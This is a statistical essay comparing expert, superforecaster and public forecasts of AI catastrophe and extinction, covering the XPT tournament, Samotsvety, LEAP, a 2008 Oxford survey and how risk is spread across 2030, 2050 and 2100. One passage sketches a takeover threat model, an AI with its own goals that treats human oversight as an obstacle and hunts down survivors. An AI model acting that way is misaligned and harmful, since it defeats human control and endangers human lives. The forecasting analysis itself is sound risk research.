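The survey after the tournament gives a rough idea of how much the timing of AGI matters to the forecasts. Superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. Their median estimate of extinction by 2100 was 0.225% overall and 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. A person who held all three views would have to put the risk without AGI by 2070 at about 0.11%. If that person raised the chance of AGI from 13% to 80%, their overall estimate of extinction risk would more than triple, to about 0.8%. This is still well below the 2% that the AI experts in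 the same survey had given during the tournament, so correcting the superforecasters' timing would close only part of the gap.

Someone who was wrong about how fast AI would improve might also be wrong about its dangers for the same reason, such as dismissing the whole field as hype. But AI can do less harm than expected even when it is more capable than expected. Models matched expert virologists on a written test years before most forecasters expected, yet novices who used models in a laboratory trial did no better than those who had only the internet.

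### Accuracy did not track beliefs about long-run risk

The XPT's organisers had hoped to use short-range results to judge whose long-range forecasts deserved more trust. They sorted participants by accuracy on the settled questions and compared their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The participants who best predicted the events that have happened so far did not give lower probabilities of AI catastrophe than the others. This weakens one argument for the lower estimates. Participants who were best at predicting other forecasters' answers did give lower probabilities, which would support the low estimates if the same people were also best at predicting events.

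Forecasting skill may still be relevant to long-run risk, because a score from 38 questions contains a lot of luck, which makes a real relationship harder to detect. Suppose the true correlation between skill and worry is 0.2, but only a quarter of the variation in scores reflects skill. The expected observed correlation is then 0.2 × √0.25, or 0.1. With 169 people, a correlation must reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so a study like this would miss the relationship about three times in four.

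In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published in September 2024, Karger expected the results to be "muddled", with experts perhaps doing better on AI. He also warned that the results might not reveal much, because worried and unworried participants had made surprisingly similar short-range forecasts. If both groups expect the same things over the next two years, the outcomes can't show which group is right about the century.

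An overall accuracy score also mixes questions about AI with questions about nuclear weapons and hydrogen. A score based only on AI would probably favor the more worried participants, since the AI experts were more worried and closer to the truth on all four results. But it would depend on very few questions, all about what models can do.

### What 2030 will add

The next group of questions, which resolves in 2030, covers the date of the first advanced AI system, US spending on computer research, the share of people in work or looking for it in rich countries, and software's share of the American economy. The labour question may be the most useful because it concerns AI's effect on society and not just its abilities.

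Superforecasters also gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. If he does, that will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.09 to 1.

The forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2030 will be even less useful for judging accuracy, unless a catastrophe happens. Superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance and AI experts 0.35%, so if none happens, the result will favour the superforecasters by a factor of about 1.003. Outside AI, both groups expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk.

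### Why small probabilities are hard to check

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 0.1% chance, another gives it 1%, and it doesn't happen. A common scoring method squares the error, so the penalties are 0.000001 and 0.0001. A 50% forecast would receive 0.25. Compared with that, the first two penalties are almost the same, although the forecasts differ by a factor of ten.

It takes many events to tell which of the two forecasters is more accurate. If 100 independent events each have a 1% chance, the chance that none of them happens is 37%. With 300 events, it falls to 5%, compared with 74% if each event has a 0.1% chance. Researchers can assemble 300 questions about rare accidents, but not 300 independent questions about whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity.

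The abstract of the journal article by Karger and colleagues acknowledges limits on how well even skilled forecasters can anticipate rare or unprecedented events.

### From 2% to one in 30 million

The strongest evidence that estimates of small probabilities are unstable comes from the public. The XPT's organisers recruited several hundred people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and asked them how likely extinction was by 2100. The median answers were 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. These fell between the superforecasters' and experts' medians, which made Karger wonder at first whether the tournament had been worthwhile.

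The team then showed the same people the known probabilities of eight or ten other events, some of them very rare. Their median estimates fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, which are drops by factors of 750,000 and 600,000.

The second survey both added the examples and replaced percentages with "1 in X". In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the tournament results, readers disagreed about which change mattered more. One thought the examples of rare events had lowered the answers. Another thought the format alone was enough to do this, because people usually see percentages in elections and "1 in a million" in lotteries. A reader suggested testing this by pairing percentages with examples of rare events and "1 in X" with examples of common ones, such as rolling a five on a die.

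The lower figures aren't necessarily more accurate, since some people seem to have picked the lowest number on the list to mean "very unlikely". High figures can be just as imprecise. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause extinction at around 15%.

Examples can also raise an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez to estimate the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the chance of death by lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the roughly 1 in 50,000 that Karger remembered. This is only one example and proves little, but it shows that reference points can inform estimates as well as bias them.

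### Would experts change their answers too?

An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect among the superforecasters and experts, who had not taken part in the experiment. A critic in the comments agreed but pointed out that a smaller effect could still be enormous, for example, if superforecasters' estimates fell by a factor of 1,000 and experts' by a factor of 10,000.

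With those invented figures, the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 would become about 1 in 260,000, and the experts' 3% would become about 1 in 330,000. The disagreement between the groups would disappear. There is no evidence that this would happen, but if the format affected one group more than the other, it could create or hide a gap that looks like a difference of opinion.

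Experts' forecasts can depend on how a question is worded. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, asked some respondents for the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened, and others for the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 or 50 years. The two versions are logically equivalent, since anyone who thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening within 25 years should name the year 25 years away as their 50% date. Yet the wording affected the answers to every forecasting question in the survey, so the survey team averaged the two versions. The questions were about mid-range probabilities, so the result doesn't show how much wording would change experts' estimates of very rare events.

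Pavel Atanasov, who works with the institute, has been leading a larger experiment on low and medium probabilities. It can measure accuracy because some rare events, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges, have known frequencies. By September 2024 the team had forecasts from a few hundred people, and some ways of asking had produced more accurate answers than others. Karger did not yet know whether those differences would persist. He hopes to move gradually to harder questions, such as how likely a random person will be to die from lightning 50 years from now, where past frequencies still help but less than they do for the present.

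All this matters most for extinction and for very near dates, where the superforecasters' medians are as low as 0.0001%. It matters little for LEAP's 62% chance of an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. It is less clear how much it matters for the XPT's 10% threshold, where the superforecasters' 2.13% for 2100 is almost the same as the public's estimate for extinction before seeing the list of rare events.

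### The Samotsvety forecasters

In September 2022, Samotsvety (2022), a small group of skilled forecasters, put the chance of a "misaligned AI takeover" by 2100 at 25%. At almost the same time, the XPT's superforecasters gave a median estimate of 2.13% for an AI catastrophe by 2100.

Samotsvety and the XPT forecast different things. A takeover that killed few people wouldn't meet the XPT's 10% threshold, and a terrorist who used AI to kill a billion people would meet it without any takeover. Samotsvety also assumed that no catastrophe would happen before there was AI able to plan and act strategically, but this explains very little of the difference. If the chance of such an early catastrophe were 10%, Samotsvety's 25% estimate would fall only to 22.5%.

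The death toll could matter more. If only about one takeover in twelve killed a tenth of humanity within five years, a 25% chance of takeover would imply about a 2% chance of catastrophe, so the two headline figures would be compatible. But the groups' other answers suggest this isn't the whole explanation.

| Question | Samotsvety | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI | 32% within 20 years | 13% by 2070 |
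| If AGI exists by 2070 | 38% chance of existential catastrophe from AI | 1% chance of extinction by 2100, 3% by 2200 |

Samotsvety gave AGI a 32% chance by about 2042, so its figure for 2070 must be at least 32%, about two and a half times the superforecasters' 13%. Both surveys defined AGI in nearly the same words, so the gap reflects a disagreement about when AGI would come, not a difference in definition.

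The second row is harder to interpret because the two questions differed. Samotsvety's 38% was for existential catastrophe with no deadline, which includes futures in which humanity survives but permanently loses its potential. The 3% was for extinction by 2200. For these differences to explain the whole gap, only about one existential catastrophe in thirteen would have to lead to extinction by 2200. The groups probably disagreed about the danger of AGI as well as its date.

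The method of combining forecasts probably contributes less. Eli Lifland, who ran the Samotsvety survey, dropped the highest and lowest of the 11 forecasts and took the geometric mean of the odds. This method converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds, takes the nth root for n forecasts and converts the result back to a probability. For forecasts of 5%, 20% and 60%, it gives about 21%, close to the median of 20% and below the ordinary mean of 28%. Even the lowest of the 11 takeover forecasts, 3%, was above the superforecasters' median for catastrophe, and the highest was 91.5%.

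Samotsvety's membership is a better reason for caution, because some members joined through social connections, which tilted the group towards effective altruism. Lifland therefore calculated a separate figure for the five who had not been highly engaged in the movement before joining. They put the risk of takeover at 14%, more than six times the superforecasters' figure for catastrophe, though five people are a very small sample. Most of the forecasters had read or skimmed Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, and the group had discussed it over several weekly meetings. They therefore knew more about the arguments, but their forecasts were not independent of one another. The group published no reasons for its numbers.

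Samotsvety's members were chosen mainly for strong records on forecasting platforms, and a few were also superforecasters. A commenter on a forum copy of the group's post, *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts*, calculated that Lifland alone was about as accurate on the forecasting site Metaculus as its whole community. Lifland gives Samotsvety's forecasts more weight than those of superforecasters, but admits to bias. As in the XPT, people on both sides have good short-range records, so the records don't settle who is right about 2100.

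### The Unjournal's reviews

The Unjournal, which publishes expert reviews of research papers, released two reviews of the XPT report in mid-2024, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2*. It later had the AI model Claude compare the reviews' criticisms with the paper's journal version. That comparison, *Deep Analysis*, is unverified, but it quotes the main points from The Unjournal's summary of the reviews.

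One criticism is that the confidence intervals don't adequately capture the uncertainty. The XPT team calculated them by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the actual participants and seeing how much the median varies. This method estimates how much the result might change with different participants of the same kind, but not how far the whole group might be from the truth. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the upper end of the superforecasters' interval was only about twice the lower end, yet individual superforecasters' estimates for extinction from AI alone differed by a factor of up to 100 billion.

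The reviewers also objected that the researchers had not measured how much the forecasts depended on one another. Suppose each team had 12 members and the correlation between teammates' answers was 0.2. The 88 superforecasters' forecasts would then be equivalent to about 28 independent ones (88 ÷ (1 + 11 × 0.2)), and the intervals should be nearly twice as wide.

Another concern was that participants could see earlier forecasts before making their own. The background material on AI listed seven estimates from other sources, four of them 5%. The AI experts' first median for extinction by 2100 was 6%, so the list may have influenced them. The superforecasters saw the same material and began at 0.5%, so it can't have determined everyone's answers.

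The summary also lists concerns about how experts were chosen, the lack of training, how forecasts were combined, how questions about rare events were asked, and how dropouts were treated. The published medians include people who left early, which keeps their opinions but mixes first impressions with forecasts that had been debated for months.

According to *Deep Analysis*, the XPT team did not reply to The Unjournal in writing. In the journal version, the team did add a comparison with Delphi studies and concede that letting participants know after the first stage who had written what "may have been a mistake", since people find it easier to change their minds in private. Anonymity may not have helped much, though, since the experts in the 2025 Delphi study were anonymous and still disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe after three rounds. The journal version does not include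 the additional statistical tests that the reviewers wanted. In a comment on the institute's announcement, The Unjournal acknowledged that its reviewers, or Claude, might be wrong about the need for such changes, and invited the XPT team to respond.

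## How probability falls as the death toll rises

People who disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is may still agree about how often one would end in extinction. For 2100, the XPT superforecasters' medians were 2.13% for an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity and 0.38% for extinction. The AI experts' medians were 12% and 3%. Taken at face value, these figures imply that superforecasters expected about 18% of such catastrophes to end in extinction, and experts expected 25%.

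Every extinction by 2100 would also count as a catastrophe. Even if births stopped, many people alive in 2022 would still be alive in 2100, so the population could fall below 5,000 by then only through a period of mass death.

The experts' median probability was 5.6 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and 7.9 times for extinction. Most of the disagreement was about how likely AI was to kill a tenth of humanity. Different views about how often such a catastrophe would end in extinction account for only a factor of 1.4.

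For nuclear weapons, experts and superforecasters disagreed more about extinction than about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the XPT's 13 nuclear experts gave 8% for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 and 0.55% for extinction, while superforecasters gave 4% and 0.074%. The experts' figure was twice as high for catastrophe but more than seven times as high for extinction. The institute suggests that the groups disagreed more about nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, than about the chance of a nuclear conflict. Better climate models could narrow that disagreement, but there is no equivalent way to narrow the one about AI.

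The superforecasters and AI experts who best predicted others' answers expected a smaller share of AI catastrophes to end in extinction. Based on Hadshar's medians for the top fifth of each group, that share is about 5% for superforecasters and 8% for AI experts, though the experts' figure comes from five people.

### AI compared with other hazards

The table gives the superforecasters' medians for 2100, as Hadshar reports them. The fourth column divides their probability of catastrophe by their probability of extinction.

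| Hazard | Catastrophe | Extinction | Catastrophe ÷ extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 5.6 |
| Natural hazards other than disease, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 12 |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 54 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 80 |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 556 |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 9 |

The pathogen figures are less comparable with the rest. The tournament's funders worried that discussing pathogens could spread dangerous information, so the organisers asked about them only in a survey afterwards, and participants never debated their answers.

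Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Dividing their median estimate for AI by their median for all causes gives AI 24% of the risk of catastrophe and 38% of the risk of extinction. Other forecasters give AI a larger share of the most extreme risk, about 60%. In a 2026 update, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites a mean Metaculus forecast of 5% for extinction or near-extinction by 2100, about 3 percentage points of which came from AI. It also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, which attribute 10 of 16.7 percentage points to AI.

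The 2008 Oxford survey has the same pattern over a wider range of death tolls. Sandberg and Bostrom's medians below are ordered by how much the probability falls between a million deaths and extinction.

| Hazard | 1 million deaths | 1 billion deaths | Extinction | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 2-fold |
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 5-fold |
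| Nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 10-fold |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 15-fold |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 25-fold |
| Nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 30-fold |
| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 500-fold |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1,200-fold |

By estimated probability, AI ranks seventh out of eight as a cause of a million deaths but ties for first as a cause of extinction. As the death toll rises from a million to a billion, the median estimate falls by a factor of 2 for AI, 2.5 for nanotech weapons, 3 for nuclear war and 12 for natural pandemics.

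The Oxford participants thought a huge disaster was more likely to end in extinction than the XPT superforecasters did, whatever the cause. In 2008, the Oxford participants rated a billion deaths from nuclear war 10 times as likely as extinction, while the superforecasters' ratio for a similar death toll was 54. The ratios were 100 and 556 for natural pandemics, and 1 and 5.6 for AI. The XPT ratio is about five and a half times the Oxford one in these three cases, and 16 times for engineered pathogens. The close match among the three is probably partly luck, but the superforecasters' doubts about extinction seem to have been general rather than specific to AI.

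### Why AI's probability falls most slowly

Most disasters eventually stop, as when a country runs out of missiles or a virus runs out of people it can reach and infect. XPT participants expected a great-power nuclear war to hit the Northern Hemisphere harder than the Southern, and expected no one to target the Arctic tundra or isolated Pacific islands. In a research review, *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) cites an estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill over 5 billion people, mostly through famine, but considers nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly. To cause extinction, a natural disease would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise almost all of them. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes how this could happen.

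An AI with goals of its own might not stop after killing a tenth of humanity. If it had killed them because they were in its way, the survivors might be in its way too, and it would still have most of the abilities it had used. It could also change its methods when one failed, whereas a virus adapts only through chance mutation. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a system that treats human oversight as an obstacle and changes the environment on a large scale regardless of whether people survive.

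This reasoning applies only when an AI is acting for itself. If a terrorist uses a chatbot to design a virus, the resulting pandemic should be about as survivable as any other engineered pandemic. Suppose half of all AI catastrophes were pandemics or nuclear wars that AI had helped people to start, and 1.5% of those ended in extinction, in line with the superforecasters' ratios for such disasters. About a third of the other half would then have to end in extinction for the overall share to be 18%. The 18% may therefore be an average of two very different kinds of disaster.

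Probability can fall slowly as the death toll rises even without an agent causing the deaths. Natural hazards such as asteroids have the second-lowest ratio in the XPT, presumably because an impact large enough to kill a tenth of humanity would affect the climate everywhere. "Mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life, could also have a low ratio. In 2024, a group of scientists called for a halt to work on them because they thought the bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. The XPT's ratio of 80 for engineered pathogens predates that warning by two years.

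A less flattering explanation is that forecasters have no record of smaller AI disasters. Pandemics and wars have killed millions, so their probabilities start high in the Oxford table and have further to fall. Superintelligent AI and nanotech weapons had killed nobody, and participants may have thought first of the well-known scenarios in which everyone dies. The three hazards whose probabilities fell least were all speculative technologies in 2008. The question also covered only superintelligent AI, which left out the ordinary systems most likely to cause a smaller disaster.

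A lack of historical precedent can't be the whole explanation, because the XPT superforecasters gave ratios of 54 for nuclear war and 80 for engineered pandemics, and neither has ever killed a tenth of humanity.

Rounding can also make probability appear to fall less steeply as the death toll rises. In a survey of 478 members of the public, the median probabilities for nuclear weapons by 2100 were 10% for catastrophe and 2% for extinction, a ratio of 5. That is lower than the superforecasters' ratio for AI, though few respondents can have had a theory of how nuclear war would kill the survivors. The public may have been rounding to whole percentages. But the Oxford participants gave 0.03% for nuclear terrorism, and the superforecasters used far smaller numbers, so rounding doesn't explain why those two groups treated AI differently.

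### How the ratio changes with the deadline

The XPT ratios above are for 2100. For earlier deadlines, most of them are much higher.

| Catastrophe ÷ extinction | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 100 | 24 | 5.6 |
| AI, AI experts | 17.5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 500 | 183 | 54 |
| Nuclear weapons, nuclear experts | 50 | 28 | 14.5 |
| Natural hazards other than disease, superforecasters | 6.5 | 11 | 12 |

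Forecasters probably expected later AI systems to be more capable. An AI in 2029 might help cause a terrible pandemic or war, but one in 2090 might be able to hunt down the survivors.

That reading fits another feature of the numbers. Subtracting the superforecasters' medians for 2050 from those for 2100 leaves 1.4 percentage points of catastrophe and 0.35 points of extinction, so about 25% of the later catastrophes would end in extinction. For the AI experts the same calculation gives 27%. Up to 2050, the shares are 4% and 22%. The two groups seem to have agreed about how deadly a late catastrophe would be and disagreed about an early one. (This is only approximate, partly because an extinction after 2050 could follow from a catastrophe before it.)

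However, the nuclear ratio also falls, from 500 to 54 among superforecasters, even though warheads, unlike AI systems, are not expected to become more intelligent. The superforecasters expected the number of warheads to rise only slightly, from 12,700 in 2024 to about 13,500 in 2040. So at least part of the fall must have some other cause.

One possible explanation is the delay between a catastrophe and the extinction it causes. If a nuclear war in 2029 led to famine and the last survivors died in 2035, it would count as a catastrophe by 2030 but not as an extinction by then. An early deadline excludes much of the aftermath of the disasters before it, while a 2100 deadline excludes only the aftermath of the last few.

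Very small forecasts are also imprecise. If the superforecasters had written 0.001% instead of 0.0001% for AI extinction by 2030, the ratio would be 10 instead of 100. They kept their small numbers in better proportion for natural hazards, which have a geological record. Their probability of extinction from those hazards was about eleven times higher for 2100 than for 2030, close to the tenfold increase in the length of the period. The ratio for 2100 is therefore more reliable, and the ratio of 100 for 2030 shows little more than that the superforecasters thought extinction was much less likely.

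### Putting the studies on one curve

Plotting all the forecasts together doesn't produce a usable curve of the probability of an AI disaster at every death toll from 50 to the whole of humanity. For 2100, the Oxford participants gave 10% to a million deaths and the XPT's AI experts gave 12% to about 800 million, so the curve would rise where it has to fall. The worried group in the adversarial collaboration gave 32% to the death of 60% of humanity, which would add a peak near the highest death tolls.

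The groups are easier to compare by how quickly their probabilities fall as the death toll rises than by the probabilities themselves. The last column of the next table shows how much the probability falls for each tenfold increase in deaths, assuming it falls steadily between the two thresholds.

| Group and deadline | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Fall per tenfold increase in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
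| LEAP experts, 2050 | 50 deaths or $100 billion: 62% | A tenth of humanity: 2% | 1.6-fold |
| Oxford participants, 2100 | 1 million deaths: 10% | 1 billion deaths: 5% | 1.3-fold |
| Metaculus users, 2100 | A tenth of humanity: 3.99% | 95% of humanity: 1.9% | 2.1-fold |
| XPT AI experts, 2100 | A tenth of humanity: 12% | All but 5,000 people: 3% | 4-fold |
| XPT superforecasters, 2100 | A tenth of humanity: 2.13% | All but 5,000 people: 0.38% | 5.6-fold |

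The probability falls gradually up to about a billion deaths and more steeply after that. Near the top of the scale, the death toll is a poor measure of how hard a catastrophe is to cause. Going from killing 95% of humanity to killing all but 5,000 people adds only about 5% to the death toll, but it requires finding nearly all of the last 400 million survivors, many of them in hard-to-reach places.

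LEAP covers the widest range of death tolls. From the lowest threshold to the highest in the Forecasting Research Institute's questions, the number of deaths rises about 16-million-fold, while the experts' median probability falls only 31-fold. A steady decline between those points would put the probability of a million deaths by 2050 at about 8% and of 10 million at about 5%. Two other results are surprisingly close to these estimates. The national security professionals surveyed in 2026 gave a median below 5% for 10 million deaths by 2050, and seven superforecasters in the conditional trees study averaged 6% for a million unintended deaths followed by an ineffective response.

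This agreement is weak evidence, because the steady decline is only an assumption. LEAP's medians imply only that the probability of a million deaths is between 2% and 62%. If the panellists thought that AI disasters would kill either a few hundred people or far more than a million, the figure would be barely above 2%.

The Delphi study doesn't show how probability falls above a million deaths, because the top level of MIT FutureTech's scale, "catastrophic", has no upper limit. For dangerous capabilities, the experts' average scores imply that harm at the "severe" level or above was between 1.3 and 3.5 times as likely as catastrophic harm, depending on how they spread the rest of their points. That is a very gentle decline for a ten-thousandfold increase in deaths, but financial or political damage could also meet either threshold.

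Saeri and colleagues think the spread of points across the upper levels reflects uncertainty about how large the harm will be, not about whether it will occur. But experts who were each certain of a different level could produce the same spread.

The choice of forecasters affects the estimates as much as the death toll does. The XPT's AI experts gave a median probability of a catastrophe by 2050 nearly seven times as high as the superforecasters' median. At the rate that probability falls in LEAP, the death toll would have to rise ten-thousandfold to lower the probability by the same factor. Some of the fall between LEAP's two thresholds may come from the higher one's stricter wording about causation.

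### What a ratio of medians leaves out

All the XPT ratios in this section divide one group median by another, and the result may not describe anyone in the group. Suppose five people give these answers:

| Person | Catastrophe | Extinction | Share of catastrophes ending in extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 0.4% | 80% |
| B | 1% | 0.9% | 90% |
| C | 2% | 0.02% | 1% |
| D | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
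| E | 20% | 1% | 5% |

The five forecasters' median estimate of the share of catastrophes that would end in extinction is 5%. Dividing the median probability of extinction (0.4%) by the median probability of catastrophe (2%) gives 20%, which is not close to any individual forecaster's share. A and B think catastrophe is unlikely but would nearly always end in extinction, while C and D think it almost never would.

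In the XPT, the superforecasters' median estimates for extinction from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other natural hazards add up to about 0.47%, less than half of their 1% median for extinction from any cause. The superforecasters may have assigned some probability to other causes, but the gap could also arise because medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for the total.

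LEAP's method of calculating each person's ratio first would avoid the problem, but it requires individual answers to both questions. The closest analysis of individual XPT answers, Grilo's *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (2024), covers only extinction and doesn't pair those answers with the same people's forecasts of catastrophe. It does show how widely individual forecasts can vary around a median. Excluding answers of exactly zero, the 95th-percentile forecast for AI extinction, expressed as a yearly risk, was 489,000 times the 5th-percentile forecast. For nuclear extinction, the factor was about 5,800.

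Seven of the 163 forecasts for AI extinction were exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters. A probability of catastrophe can't be divided by a zero probability of extinction, so an analysis of individuals should use the inverse ratio, the share of catastrophes that end in extinction. For these forecasters that share is zero, provided they gave catastrophe some chance.

In Grilo's figures for all participants, the median yearly risk of extinction from AI was about 10 times that from nuclear weapons, and the mean was about 6 times. The estimated extinction risk is therefore much higher for AI whether medians or means are used.

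Asking for the conditional probability directly avoids the division. In *Ragnarök Question Series*, Tamay asked Metaculus users whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurred, would reduce the population by 95% or more. In late 2024, the median answer from 226 forecasters was 68% and the mean was 60%. At about the same time, the Metaculus forecast for the equivalent question about a biological catastrophe was 8%. For a climate disaster, the median answer from 188 forecasters was 1%, but a few much higher answers raised the mean to 6.6%.

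These forecasts are the best evidence that the slow decline in AI's probability as the death toll rises is more than an effect of dividing medians, since each person estimated the share directly. The 68% isn't comparable with the XPT's 18% or 25%, because a 95% fall in population would leave about 400 million people alive, 80,000 times the XPT's limit for extinction. Metaculus users also choose which questions to answer, and they have little reason to be careful with this one, because nobody can score a conditional forecast unless the catastrophe happens.

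## How the forecast risk is spread over 2030, 2050 and 2100

The XPT and LEAP asked about the same three dates, so their forecasts also show when participants expected the danger from AI to be greatest. Subtracting each cumulative forecast from the next and dividing by the years between them gives the average yearly risk. For the XPT's AI experts and the 10% threshold, the steps are:

- Up to 2030: 0.35 ÷ 8 = 0.04 percentage points a year
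- 2030 to 2050: (5 − 0.35) ÷ 20 = 0.23 points a year
- 2050 to 2100: (12 − 5) ÷ 50 = 0.14 points a year

The table applies the same steps to all of Hadshar's medians for AI.

| Percentage points a year | To 2030 | 2030 to 2050 | 2050 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.001 | 0.036 | 0.028 |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.0025 | 0.054 | 0.038 |
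| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.00001 | 0.0015 | 0.007 |

Both groups placed the highest yearly risk of catastrophe between 2030 and 2050. The yearly risk rises after 2030 by about 5-fold for the experts and 29-fold for the superforecasters. The fall after 2050 is much less certain. The yearly risk would have been highest after 2050 for the superforecasters if their 2050 median had been 0.6% instead of 0.73%, and for the experts if theirs had been 3.5% instead of 5%.

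The participants who best predicted other participants' answers put the highest yearly risk of catastrophe after 2050. For the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the yearly risk rose from 0.023 percentage points before 2050 to 0.027 after it. For the top fifth of AI experts, who were only five people, it roughly doubled, from about 0.024 to 0.05.

These are averages over long periods, so they don't show which year is the most dangerous. The experts' 7 points after 2050 could be 0.3 points a year for ten years and then 0.1 a year for forty, which would put the peak danger in the 2050s.

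### Extinction comes later than catastrophe

Superforecasters placed 92% of this century's extinction risk from AI after 2050 (0.35 of 0.38 percentage points), but only 66% of the catastrophe risk (1.4 of 2.13 percentage points). For the AI experts, the shares were much closer, at 63% for extinction and 58% for catastrophe.

If the risk is spread evenly within each period, half of the superforecasters' total catastrophe probability falls before about 2062, and half of their extinction probability before about 2073. For the experts, the dates are about 2057 and 2060. Superforecasters therefore seem to have expected a gap of a decade or so between AI that could kill a tenth of humanity and AI that could kill nearly everyone, while the experts expected a gap of about three years. Some of the gap may be the time the last survivors of a catastrophe would take to die, but that would apply to both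 groups.

The survey after the tournament found a similar pattern. Assuming AGI by 2070, superforecasters placed two-thirds of the extinction risk through 2200 in the years after 2100, at least thirty years after AGI. Experts placed only a seventh there. When the question assumed transformative AI instead, the experts' share rose to two-fifths, so the contrast was weaker. These questions also didn't exclude extinction from other causes, which an extra century leaves more time for.

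The shares for this century exclude any risk after 2100, which matters most for sceptics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics thought a very bad outcome within a thousand years was far more likely than an existential catastrophe by 2100, so most of the harm they feared probably lay after the XPT's last date.

### The arrival of AGI

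The obvious explanation for the rise after 2030 is that participants expected powerful AI to arrive then. The XPT asked when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians:

| Group | Respondents | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| AI experts | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

AGI might be most dangerous when it first appears, before people have learned to control it. The yearly risk of disaster would then rise and fall with the chance that AGI arrives that year. Alternatively, AGI might be equally dangerous in every year that it exists. The yearly risk would then track the chance that AGI has already arrived, which can only grow over time.

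These two ideas imply very different patterns of risk under the superforecasters' AGI timelines. Superforecasters put the chance of AGI arriving at about 1 percentage point per year both before and after 2050, so the yearly risk would stay almost level if the danger came from AGI's arrival. Assuming a steady rise between the forecast dates, their probability that AGI already exists averaged about 11% between 2030 and 2050 and 48% between 2050 and 2100. If living with AGI carried a constant danger each year, the yearly risk would therefore be more than four times as high after 2050.

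The superforecasters expected catastrophe risk to fall by only about a fifth and extinction risk to rise almost fivefold. They seem to have thought that a catastrophe was most likely around the time AGI arrived, but that extinction would take decades of coexisting with it.

For both outcomes, the experts' answers fit a pattern in which risk follows the arrival of AGI. Their estimate of the yearly chance that AGI arrives fell by more than half after 2050, and their estimates of yearly risk fell by 40% for catastrophe and 30% for extinction. If they had thought AGI equally dangerous in every year after it arrived, both risks should have more than doubled.

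The match is closer than such limited data can support. Only five AI experts answered the question about Bostrom, as did about a third of the superforecasters who gave forecasts for catastrophe. AI could also help start a war or a pandemic long before anyone would call it AGI.

If the danger follows AGI's arrival, the timing that forecasters gave in 2022 is out of date. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts from five kinds of experts, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years. An XPT participant who now expected AGI ten years sooner would presumably also expect much of the risk sooner, even if their total for the century stayed the same.

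### LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios

LEAP's forecasts for 2030 covered only about four and a half years. The table divides the experts' median forecasts for catastrophe as before.

| Assumption about progress by 2030 | Points a year to 2030 | 2030 to 2050 | 2050 to 2100 | Share of the century's risk before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 4% |
| None | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 6% |
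| Rapid | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 10% |

The yearly risk is highest between 2030 and 2050 under slow progress, as in the XPT, and before 2030 under rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, only a tenth of the total risk falls before 2030 because that period is so short.

The average for rapid progress may also understate the annual risk once the most capable systems exist. The scenario requires AI to match or surpass the best humans by 2030, so systems could still be much weaker in 2026 and 2027. If AI reached that level at the end of 2028 and all the risk came afterwards, the experts' 1% would be spread over two years, or half a percentage point a year.

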